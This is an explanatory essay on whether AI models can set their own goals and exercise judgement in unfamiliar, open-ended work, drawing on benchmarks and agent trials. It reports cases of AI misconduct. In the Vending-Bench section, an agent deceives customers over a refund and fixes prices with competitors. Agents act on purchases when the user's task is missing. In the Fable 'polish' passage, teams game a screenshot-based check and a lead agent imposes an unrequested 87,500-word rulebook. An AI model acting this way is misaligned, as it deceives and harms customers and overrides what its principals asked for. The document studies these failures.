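# Whether AI models can set objectives and exercise judgement in unfamiliar work, and what that means for the value of open-ended work

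## The claim and the distinctions it depends on

Large language models are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to write prose, answer questions, produce software and operate other programs. Companies now give them work that people used to do, and researchers and economists disagree about how far this will go. Many people think models do well on *specified tasks*, which come with a stated goal and a way to tell whether it has been met, but poorly on *open-ended tasks*, in which the worker must decide at least part of the goal, the method or the standard of success. Many of them also predict that, if machines are weak at open-ended work, the people who do it will keep their economic value and may gain some.

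The prediction concerns two abilities. *Objective-setting* means deciding what a piece of work should achieve, from interpreting a vague request to choosing a project unprompted. *Judgement* means deciding what matters and how much, including which option is worth pursuing and when the evidence is good enough. Concerns about both are not new. Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from early 2025, listed judgement among the capabilities that AI then lacked, and its contributors knew of no benchmark that required it.

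### How a model is trained, put to work and tested

A model is first trained to predict the next word in a passage. It assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and an optimising program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. This lowers the average of −log p(next word | preceding words) over a very large number of examples. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, explains that this stage teaches the model the structure of language, but that the model needs more training before it can hold a conversation or work through a hard mathematical problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the main techniques of that second stage: further training on selected examples, rewards for answers that human raters prefer, and rewards for answers that pass an automatic check. Rewards of the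 last kind, such as those for passing a software test or getting a sum right, are called *verifiable rewards*.

A model by itself turns an input into an output. An *agent* is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser, a code editor or a computer. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that supplies the tools, a memory and a working loop. On each pass through the loop, the model writes an action, such as a search or a command, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. The model then writes its next action based on that result. The run ends when the model stops or reaches a limit on time or money. Anyone who tests an agent therefore tests a model and a scaffold together, and a poor scaffold can make a good model look weak.

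A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of test items with a rule for scoring them, and the usual result is the share of items that a model gets right. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that they often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to the test. Test questions can also leak into the training text, so a high score may reflect memory. Because benchmarks consist mostly of specified tasks, a rising score is weak evidence about whether models can do open-ended work. For example, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's benchmark index, met the standard that the research group sets for its own employees.

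### The argument in five steps

The claim is at its strongest as a statement about reliability and about the order in which machines take over work. It need not assume that there is anything machines could never do. Laid out in full, it runs:

1. Models are reliable on tasks where training gave them a clear signal of success.
2. Open-ended work lacks that signal, or supplies one that is late, noisy and hard to trace to any single decision.
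3. Models are therefore unreliable at open-ended work.
4. Much valuable work is open-ended.
5. AI will therefore take over specified tasks first, and human objective-setting and judgement will keep their value.

*Verifiability*, a short essay by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy from November 2025, proposes a mechanism for the opening step. It argues that a model improves fastest at tasks it can practise, which requires that the model can start afresh, make many attempts efficiently and have each one rewarded automatically. Software repair meets all three conditions, because a developer can restore the broken code, let the model try thousands of repairs and have an automated test score each one. A shop that raises its prices meets none of them, since it cannot go back and try a different price on the same customers. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, which draws on expert interviews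 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise notes that the consequences of strategic decisions take a long time to appear and are difficult to attribute to particular actions.

The argument that a missing signal makes work unreliable also assumes that skill acquired on checkable tasks carries over poorly to other tasks, a premise people usually leave out. Karpathy partly concedes the gap, allowing that a model may still learn an uncheckable task by imitation or by generalising from what it has practised, though he treats both as weaker routes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whom The Yale Review quotes, says more bluntly that models "generalize dramatically worse than people." But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, observes that developers first built reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple coding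 problems, and that those models are now useful in many other fields. If such transfer is strong, the first two steps of the argument can both be true and the third false.

The conclusion also requires that demand for open-ended work remain strong while specified work becomes cheap, and that enough people be able to do open-ended work well.

Narayanan (2026), a Princeton computer scientist, is among those who accept most of the argument. In the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan expects AI to amplify people and urges them to build agency, taste and judgement. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) describes a book by three economists who expect the messiest jobs, rather than the hardest, to survive AI. Jason Furman, who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, separates the work AI can do from the work it can't by seniority. In *AI Could Do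 My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he writes that he would reluctantly choose today's AI systems over 20 of the council's staff. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds experimental support. It reports that agents completed all the engineering in two research projects but could not make substantial progress on the research questions.

Patel is the most direct opponent. He grants that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but disputes how long that will last. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that there is very little evidence that AI systems "can ask powerful questions". Patel answers that they have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without that ability. He then argues that AI research also has plenty of checkable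 measures, so models good only at checkable work could build successors good at everything. A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that someone has to define a metric before a machine can optimise for it, and that most of the work is turning fuzzy aims into metrics that resist gaming. Patel answered that such metrics already exist, for example how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen.

Others object to how people frame the claim. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of sceptics who respond to each new achievement by naming another as the real test. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course. The first version was accurate but joyless, and he could not tell whether the model's taste or his own request was to blame.

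This question is hard to settle with evidence. Jang's *Underdetermination at the frontier* quotes a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that explains why. A doubter can say that any newly automated task was "unusually easy to delineate, describe, and assess performance on", while an optimist can call any remaining failure a temporary bottleneck. Both replies are easier to test once it is clear which feature of a task is supposed to make it hard for AI.

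### Four properties of a task

People tend to conflate four things when they call work "open-ended": who sets the goal, whether anyone can check success, whether the task resembles the model's training, and how long the task is. Each could cause failure in a different way.

When nobody has stated the goal, an agent can do excellent work on the wrong problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but having great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

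A check supplies the reward during training. On the job, an agent can use it to discard a bad attempt before anyone else sees it, and to know when to stop.

It is harder to tell from outside how closely a task resembles a model's training. A task is *out of distribution* when it differs from what the model was trained on in a way that affects whether the model's learned methods work, and a difference that looks trivial to a person can be enough. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that adding an irrelevant detail to simple word problems, such as the size of a few kiwis, made the models they tested do substantially worse.

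Long tasks are harder to complete because the risk of error accumulates with each step. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, and one mistake ruins the job, its chance of finishing 100 independent steps is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. At 0.999 per step, it is about 90%. This calculation doesn't apply to an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes, which is one reason a good check can make a long task manageable.

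Four jobs show how the properties combine. The lengths are rough figures for a person.

| Job | Who sets the goal | Can anyone check success? | Does it resemble training? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a failing software test | The employer | Yes, automatically and within seconds | Closely | Minutes to hours |
| Prove a stated but unsolved theorem | Whoever stated it | Yes; a computer can check a formal proof | In its methods, though no solution exists to learn from | Months to decades |
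| Write a routine press release | The client, for the most part | Only by a reader's opinion | Closely | An hour or two |
| Find out why a shop's customers leave, and what to do about it | The worker, in large part | Late and uncertainly | In general method; the facts are peculiar to the shop | Weeks to months |

Models write competent press releases, even though no program can score a press release the way a test scores a software repair. They can do this because the training text contains many examples and human raters have rewarded clear prose. The "clear signal" in the argument's first step therefore has to include imitation and human preference as well as verifiable rewards. Under that broader definition, models can do some work that has no automatic check, and the people who do that work are exposed to automation.

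An AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem suggests that novelty and length alone don't put a task beyond AI models. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed multi-day independent projects and mathematical problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. By November, Patel could cite the Millennium Prize problem, which an AI had solved in 88 hours. Patel adds that progress has been greater in the parts of mathematics that rely mostly on checking, such as finding counterexamples. Even so, a model completed a long and unfamiliar task when the goal was fixed and the answer could be checked. Deciding which theorem to work on is a separate task that requires *research taste*, or judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before their outcomes are known.

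The shop is difficult in all these ways, so a failure there is hard to interpret. An agent that gives the owner bad advice may have misread what the owner cares about, had no way to test its diagnosis, met customers unlike any in its training text, or lost track of the work in the third week. A clarifying question would fix the first problem and a better memory the last, but neither would help with a diagnosis that nobody can test for a year. If the agent failed because of the project's length, the human economic advantage should shrink as agents learn to sustain longer projects, but it could last much longer if the cause was the lack of a way to test the diagnosis.

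A job can also leave the goal open and still have a clear test of success. Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. Earnings are easy to measure, but the agent had to choose the business itself. It screened 22 ideas and settled on a service that would alert equipment sales representatives to planned park and water projects. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, thought the plan was plausible, but he stopped the experiment before the plan could be tested in the market.

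### Ability and authority

An agent may be able to set a good objective but lack permission to act on it. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil compare this to an employee who could do a task alone but may still need a manager's approval. They rate each agent on two five-level scales, one for what it can do and one for what the company allows. An agent's ability limits how much permission it can have, but the company may allow less. At the third level of permission, people supervise the agent's actions. At the fourth, they set goals and constraints and leave the steps to the agent, and at the fifth they set only policies. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay within the lowest three levels.

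*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead sorts agents by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It too treats autonomy as something a designer can choose independently of capability. Yet most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

The distinction affects what counts as evidence. If few companies let agents choose objectives, the reason may be caution about liability, which would make it weak evidence of what the agents could do. The distinction also supports the conclusion of the five-step argument in a second way, which would hold even if models became excellent at open-ended work. In the ExxonMobil scheme, people write the policies even at the highest level, so greater ability alone would not let a machine set the final objective.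 A shop owner might likewise keep the decision about prices because the owner bears the loss. But keeping authority protects the owner's role, not necessarily the jobs of everyone who now helps the owner decide. An owner who spends ten minutes approving an agent's plan still controls the shop but may no longer need a consultant.

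## Working out a goal that has not been stated

The simplest kind of objective-setting is working out a goal that somebody else already has. A new employee does this when a manager asks for "something on last quarter's returns" and is then unavailable to answer questions. The best-known test of this ability in AI models uses video games that come without instructions. Between March and September 2026, models went from almost total failure on this test to a near-perfect score. Researchers have also begun to test what models do when a person's request is missing or has changed, and those results are less encouraging.

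### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released the games in March 2026 under the name ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's technical report, describes how they work. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action per turn, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The grid contains no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing video games. A model receives a short prompt that explains how to submit a move and includes the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but it is not told what counts as winning.

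The player therefore has to try things to see what they do, work out the rules from the results, infer what would count as winning, and plan a series of moves that gets there. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game labelled cd82, in which one key turns a container, another applies paint, and a pattern sits in the top left of the screen. The player has to discover, without being told, that the goal is to reproduce the pattern by turning the container the right way before applying the paint. Each game has at least six levels. The first is so easy that random moves occasionally win it, which gives the player an example of success to learn from. Later levels combine the rules in harder ways.

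The score depends on how few actions the model needs. If a typical successful person completed a level in *h* actions and the model took *a*, the model's score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², with a little extra credit for beating the person. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes four times as many scores about 6%. Later levels count for more, and the total is an average across games. Because of the squaring, a model can't do well by trying everything until something works. Only moves in the game count, so there is no penalty for thinking longer between them.

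ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put humans at 100% and the best AI systems at 0.26%. The human figure means only that at least two of the roughly ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and people completed the game in 145 of them, or 42%. In one game, two of 14 players finished. A model that scores 100% has therefore done considerably better than the average person tested.

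At first, models came nowhere near that. The technical report, which the Foundation revised in April after making the scoring slightly more lenient, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model at launch, with 0.50%. The next versions did no better, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records from these two and found that they often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 identified both the turning and the painting within six moves but never connected them to the pattern. The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Breakout. Sometimes they won by accident, as when Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in the false belief that clicking teleported its character. It kept that belief in the second level and got stuck.

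By late July, Claude Opus 5 held the official ARC-AGI-3 record at 30.2%, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that this new model had scored 99.9%.

### The dispute over memory

Part of that jump came from the scaffold. The Foundation's standard scaffold discards a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model can see only its recent moves and any notes it wrote in its visible reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that this forced GPT-5.6 Sol to figure out the game afresh on each turn. OpenAI's engineers switched on two features of the company's own software, one that keeps the private reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it when the record grows too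 long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same games.

The Foundation had originally meant to keep such help out of its official results because a scaffold's designers can supply some of the intelligence themselves, as a team at Duke University did when it built one around a few of the public games. With that scaffold, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but still scored 0% on another. In a reply to OpenAI reported by The Decoder, Chollet accordingly objected to scaffolds that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

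ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning. The adapter run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the standard run. Memory mattered more than the amount of thinking, since Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". With the standard scaffold, it scored higher on "none" (35.2%) than on "low" (17.5%), perhaps because a model with no private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the scaffold keeps.

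TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises many reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra had the adapter. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. This correction is fair for claims about how much the model improved, but the higher figure seems more informative about whether AI can work out an unstated goal. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and OpenAI uses the same two settings in the products people use for work. The lower figure partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself, but even that figure is more than a hundred times the best score at launch.

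In an adapter run that scored 98.6%, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. Once a model learns how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to win. The run was expensive, though, at roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in the official test set. The Foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus small bonuses for winning.

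Later results support the same conclusion. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that Astra's successor had reached 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) says that this result also required an adapter, and that the winner of the Foundation's separate contest for open-source systems scored 72.56%. The winner's score is weaker evidence of a general ability because contestants build their entries for this benchmark.

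The same worry applies in a milder form to the commercial models. The official games are secret, but a developer could still train a model on huge numbers of similar ones. The Foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static coloured-grid puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours in its reasoning without having been told it. OpenAI states that the two settings in its scaffold don't target ARC-AGI-3, but this doesn't settle what Astra practised on during training. If it practised on many similar games, its score shows mastery of a type of puzzle and is weaker evidence of how well it works out unstated goals elsewhere.

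ARC Prize accepts that Astra met the benchmark's standard, which was to make sense of an unfamiliar world and achieve goals in it without specific instructions. But it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and it points out that the games, unlike the real world, have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals".

### When the request is missing or unclear

A worker who gets a vague request can ask for clarification, which is never possible in the games. Handling the request well means noticing that something is missing, deciding whether it matters enough to interrupt someone, and either asking a useful question or making a sensible guess. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Su and Cardie and by Matsnev in which models detected an ambiguity but didn't ask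 about it.

In their own experiment, Liu and colleagues selected 400 moments from partly completed runs in three simulated environments (household chores, simple science experiments and an online shop) and replaced the task description with the meaningless text "xxxx". They kept everything else the same, including the record of earlier actions, and told the model in the prompt that it could ask a question instead of acting. Each model responded ten times to each moment. The table gives the share of responses in which the model carried on with an action.

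| Model | Household chores | Science experiments | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

In some responses, the models acknowledged that the task was missing and acted anyway. They were more likely to act when the situation suggested an obvious next step. In the household environment, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when there was such a step, but in only 28.9% when it still had to make a choice, such as which object or destination. For example, an agent that has picked up a book and walked to a shelf will tend to put the book there, even though the user may have wanted it on the desk.

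These numbers probably overstate the problem for ordinary work. People seldom send a request consisting only of "xxxx", and some of the actions were presumably harmless, such as opening a cupboard, which might even reveal what the task was. Buying a product is more serious, and the models carried on most often in the shop, where a purchase can look like the natural next step once every option has been selected.

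The results of a second experiment are harder to explain away because the models were told the task. The researchers trained seven smaller open models on recordings of agents doing these jobs. They then stopped partway through a recording and replaced the task with one for which the recorded next action would be wrong. In most settings, the longer a model had trained, the more often it took the recorded action anyway. One model, told to put two phones in a safe, restated the instruction correctly but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

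Liu and colleagues suggest that imitation itself may be responsible. Training rewards a model for predicting the recorded action, and if the surroundings are enough to predict it, the model can do so without learning to use the task. To correct this, they measured how much each response depends on the task. Let *L* be the average of −log p over the words of a recorded response, given the original task, and *L*′ the same average given a different task. The ratio ρ = *L*′/*L* is high when the response makes sense only for the original task. Their method adds a penalty, proportional to log ρ₀ − log ρ, whenever the ratio falls below ρ₀, its value at the start of training. On out-of-distribution tasks, this raised the average success rates of two small models, Qwen3-8B from 42.5% to 47.6% and Qwen3-14B from 47.1% to 52.6%. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol carried on for the same reason is unknown, because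 nobody outside OpenAI can inspect its training in this way.

A model's surroundings can also distract it from a clear goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through a maze to a marked square. When a door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the square every time. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

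OpenAI says that newer models handle gaps in instructions better. It says GPT-6 Astra fills in routine details from context, asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for a reply before consequential decisions. OpenAI gives examples but no figures. Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra struggles to work out what users want, which suggests that the improvement is incomplete.

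### From games to clients

Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that models can sometimes succeed when nobody has stated the goal. But the player can still tell when it has guessed correctly how to win, because completing a level moves it to the next one. The winning condition also never changes, and a bad move usually does little more than lower the score. A client, by contrast, may politely accept a report and never use it, so the writer doesn't find out whether it was what the client needed.

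An agent that acts on cues from its surroundings may succeed in a game but cause trouble with a client. In ARC-AGI-3, the surroundings are the only evidence of the goal, and a designer arranged them so that people could work it out, so an agent that follows them will do well. In Liu and colleagues' online shop, the same readiness to follow cues leads to a purchase that perhaps nobody wanted. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, although they come from different models and nobody seems to have run both tests on the same one.

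Some goals can't be inferred because the person hasn't formed them yet. A shop owner who asks why customers are leaving may read the first analysis and realise that the real question is whether to sell the shop. The useful skill is to show the owner early results, notice the change of mind and adapt while keeping the parts of the original request that still apply. OpenAI says that earlier models sometimes treated a new message as a new goal and forgot the original request, and that Astra does this less. ARC-AGI-3 can't test this claim because its goals stay fixed.

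Someone who takes the games more seriously could reply that few employees help clients discover what they want from life. Most work out what a manager or customer already has in mind, using past examples, office conventions and reactions to drafts. If that is most of what people mean by open-ended work, a system that infers hidden goals as well as people do could take over much of it, even if it never had an original aim.

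The reply is persuasive, but it depends on how much feedback the agent can get. The Foundation reports that people need about 50 actions to finish one of the later levels in a public game, and the game responds to each one, but a client might look at only three drafts. An agent can make up some of the difference by reading old reports and correspondence, which takes none of the client's time. It should therefore infer goals best in routine work for an organisation that keeps good records, and worst for a new client who has written nothing down.

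## Choosing goals when no task is given

Setting an objective is harder when nobody has a goal in mind. A manager may give a new employee a week with no assigned work and hope for something useful, or an investor may hand over money and ask only that it grow. An agent given such a request has to come up with its own goal, whereas a player in ARC-AGI-3 has to find one that a designer has hidden. Many goals would satisfy the request, so the agent's choice should be judged by whether the goal was worth the effort.

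### What makes a self-chosen goal good

Researchers worked on this problem long before language models. In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving artificial agents a form of curiosity. In a simple version, the agent predicts what it will observe next and receives a reward equal to its error, such as the squared distance ‖*s* − *ŝ*‖² between the observation *s* and the prediction *ŝ*. This reward draws the agent towards things it hasn't seen before. It can also keep the agent watching a screen of random static, which stays unpredictable however long the agent watches.

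Later systems chose whole goals instead of seeking single surprises. Researchers call such agents *autotelic*. In 2019, Cédric Colas and colleagues built one called CURIOUS, which controlled a simulated robot arm and practised most where its success rate was changing fastest. If *C*(*t*) is the success rate on some type of goal at time *t*, the learning progress over the last interval of length τ is |*C*(*t*) − *C*(*t* − τ)|. A goal whose success rate has just risen from 10% to 30% scores 0.2. Goals that the agent always or never achieves score zero, so it spends little time on them.

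A goal can be new and learnable without helping an agent reach later goals. Voyager, a 2023 agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft, partly addressed this by saving the programs it wrote for each task and reusing them in later ones. It also proposed each task based on what it already had. For example, a wooden pickaxe lets the player mine stone, which can be used to make a better pickaxe.

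Since this work, the field has mainly judged goals by their novelty, learnability and usefulness to later goals. These criteria suit an agent whose purpose is to explore, but they don't measure whether anyone would want the result, which matters a great deal to an employer.

Inventing goals that resemble people's doesn't show that a model can choose its own goals when no task is given. NYU's *AI generates playful, human-like games* describes a project in which people invented nearly 100 games for virtual rooms full of objects, and a model learned from them to invent its own. Human raters could not tell the model's games from people's. But these games only had to be possible and fun, and the model's developers had already decided that it should invent games.

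### An agent left to itself

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, tested whether an ordinary language model could choose its own tasks without extra training. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and gave it tools to list, read and write files. Its standing instructions were to be curious, explore its surroundings and write down its progress. At the start of each run, the agent read any message from the user and proposed a task, which could replace one set by the user. It then planned, wrote code and looked at the results until it was done. It saved a summary to a file, which was its only memory between runs.

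The agent was reliable on detailed tasks. When asked to predict the user's next question, it found the program that was running it, located the list of questions inside and gave the right answer. It failed on tasks that the researchers had deliberately made vague, sometimes because it gave up early and sometimes because it barely explored.

With no task, the model solved the problems it set itself but chose them badly. Over several runs it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs to test for square and perfect numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these exercises are common in the text such models learn from. By the older criteria, the problems were learnable, but hardly novel and of little use for what came next.

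Some of the repetition came from incomplete records. The agent sometimes finished a task without recording it, or recorded the result but not the task, and then proposed the same task in the next run. Its choices were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to save the task, the action and the outcome together. The agent also failed to save users' feedback, so although it adjusted its next choice sensibly, the effect soon wore off.

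The wording of the instructions also mattered. The agent looked at the files around it only when the instructions encouraged exploration, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones.

The paper describes what the researchers saw but gives no success rates and doesn't compare models. Qwen3-4B was also far from the best model of its time, so the paper is more useful as a list of things that can go wrong than as evidence of what AI can't do. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, ran a similar test with six leading models in September 2025. In 18 runs without a task, some models organised projects and carried them through several rounds, while others investigated their own thinking or speculated about their own nature. The behaviour depended heavily on the model. Few employers would pay for the speculation, but the stronger models did more than write calculators.

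Newer models seem to do better in informal trials. Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to create "the most impressive thing" he could share with his readers when the model launched. It chose to make a film entirely in code, with a twist ending, and he gave it no feedback along the way. Turner (2026), in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, adapted the same prompt for the newsletter Paired Ends, whose name is a term from DNA sequencing. Fable apparently took its goal from that name. In about 15 minutes, it built a web page that writes a sentence as DNA, simulates reading it in short, error-filled pieces, and tries to put it back together twice, once using information about which pieces form pairs and once without it.

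That is a far better choice than a leap-year checker, but both users supplied an audience and a purpose, and each published only one result. Repeating the 2025 experiment with Fable would mean running the model many times without a task or an audience and counting how often it produced the same idea.

### Running a business

In trials where an agent runs a business over a long period, the owner sets the broad aim of making a profit, and the agent picks the products, suppliers and prices. As with Mollick's request for $20,000, this aim comes with a measure of success, so the trials test only how well the agent chooses smaller goals to achieve it.

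In February 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, released Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, the best result at the time, but some of its runs collapsed. In one, it lost track of its aim after wrongly concluding that the business had failed. It declared the business closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was averaging about $8,000 on a second version that simulates a full year. The instructions told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. Andon Labs found that it promised a refund it never paid and fixed prices with competitors when it had them. It pursued its aim past the point where a real owner would have objected.

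In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money in the spring of 2025. It sold metal cubes below cost after they became popular with employees, gave discounts to almost anyone who argued for them, and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15. Newer models with better tools had mostly stopped the losses by December 2025. Anthropic guessed that the most helpful change was making the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Employees could still talk the agents into bad decisions. The agents supported a contract fixing the future price of onions until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such trades.

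The AI Village, run by the nonprofit Sage, gives several agents their own computers, a shared chat and a broad aim, and lets the public watch. In April 2025, the agents had to choose a charity and raise money for it, and they raised about $2,000. That December, they were told to perform random acts of kindness and sent unsolicited thank-you emails to well-known programmers, including Rob Pike, who responded furiously in public. The agents could have judged their fundraising by the amount raised, but they had no comparable way to check whether an email was kind.

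Fable 5.2's business plan from November 2026 was much better prepared than the shop in 2025. Mollick had allowed Fable only 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues of its service for equipment sales representatives, and it compiled records of what cities already owned and had paid. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of his MBA students. Fable put the chance of success at 20% to 40%, which suggests that it could see some of the risk. It also asked before sending records requests to local governments. Mollick halted the trial at that point, partly because he worried that Fable would charge customers for a poor service. The plan also relied on infrastructure that did not exist yet. No one knows yet whether Fable could notice after three months that it had chosen the wrong business.

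### What Fable did with "polish"

In June, Mollick's *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 could turn a prompt such as "Balatro, but for the game of coin flips" into a playable game. His largest trial of the later Fable 5.2 was much more open-ended and ran for weeks. He asked it to build three-dimensional worlds with teams of agents that would draw, write code and review, and he let them choose the subjects. 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese account of the trial, gives the details.

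The agents built 328 worlds in the first two days. Some were inventive, such as a denim valley with a mile-long zip opening down the middle. The quality varied, and teams that weren't talking to each other had the same ideas. Three of them separately built a whirlwind of animals, one with reindeer, one with manta rays and one with storks. The repeated number checkers of 2025 were a simpler example of the same repetition. Poor record-keeping partly explains both cases, but it doesn't explain why three teams thought of whirling animals.

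He then told Fable to stop building new worlds and polish the ones it had. The agents made polishing a contest in which a new version had to beat the old one on 12 fixed screenshots, judged blind by AI. Teams soon learned to improve those 12 views and little else. The lead agent banned this and tightened the rules, and by the next morning it had written an 84-section rulebook that nobody had asked for. Each new problem led to another rule, and no rule was ever removed. Twelve days later the rulebook had 204 sections and about 87,500 words, and just reading it took up a good part of an agent's working memory.

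A new world now needed approval of its idea, a review by three AI judges and a check of its code against the whole rulebook, which took about a day. Output fell from hundreds of new worlds a day to about ten. He had asked for some of that drop, but not for the approval process. To fix this, he had Fable set up a separate team to act as management consultants. Their report was too long and dense for him to read closely, but output recovered to more than 30 worlds a day, with most of the quality checks still in place.

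Fable had been given an aim with no measure, and its mistake was to choose a measure it could apply automatically and then defend it after it had stopped serving the aim. Writing procedures was not itself the mistake, since they had probably helped the shop in Project Vend. The same happened on a smaller scale in a research project, where Fable answered each criticism of its paper with another analysis and deleted nothing, until the paper ran to 182 pages. Nearly every project had agents acting as critics or fact-checkers, but according to 凤凰网 they only found and patched faults. None checked whether the work had become too long, too repetitive or no fun.

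Mollick noticed the same failure of judgement in the literature course. After he rejected the joyless first version, Fable produced a childish game that involved ringing bells, and he had to object again. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, so it was evidently able to make a better version but had failed to identify the need for one.

Vague management is partly to blame, as he admits about his order to "polish". He also remarks that many people would fail a test of general intelligence that ruled out anyone who builds a bureaucracy. Still, a human team would probably have asked what he meant by "polish" before writing a novel-length rulebook. These are one experienced user's impressions, and no human team worked on the same request for comparison.

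### Inability, lack of practice or restraint

One explanation for such failures is that models can't tell which goals are worth having, because they have read about many goals but have seldom experienced the results of choosing one. If so, Fable's rulebook and the calculators of 2025 have the same cause, and models won't overcome it by getting better at carrying out tasks.

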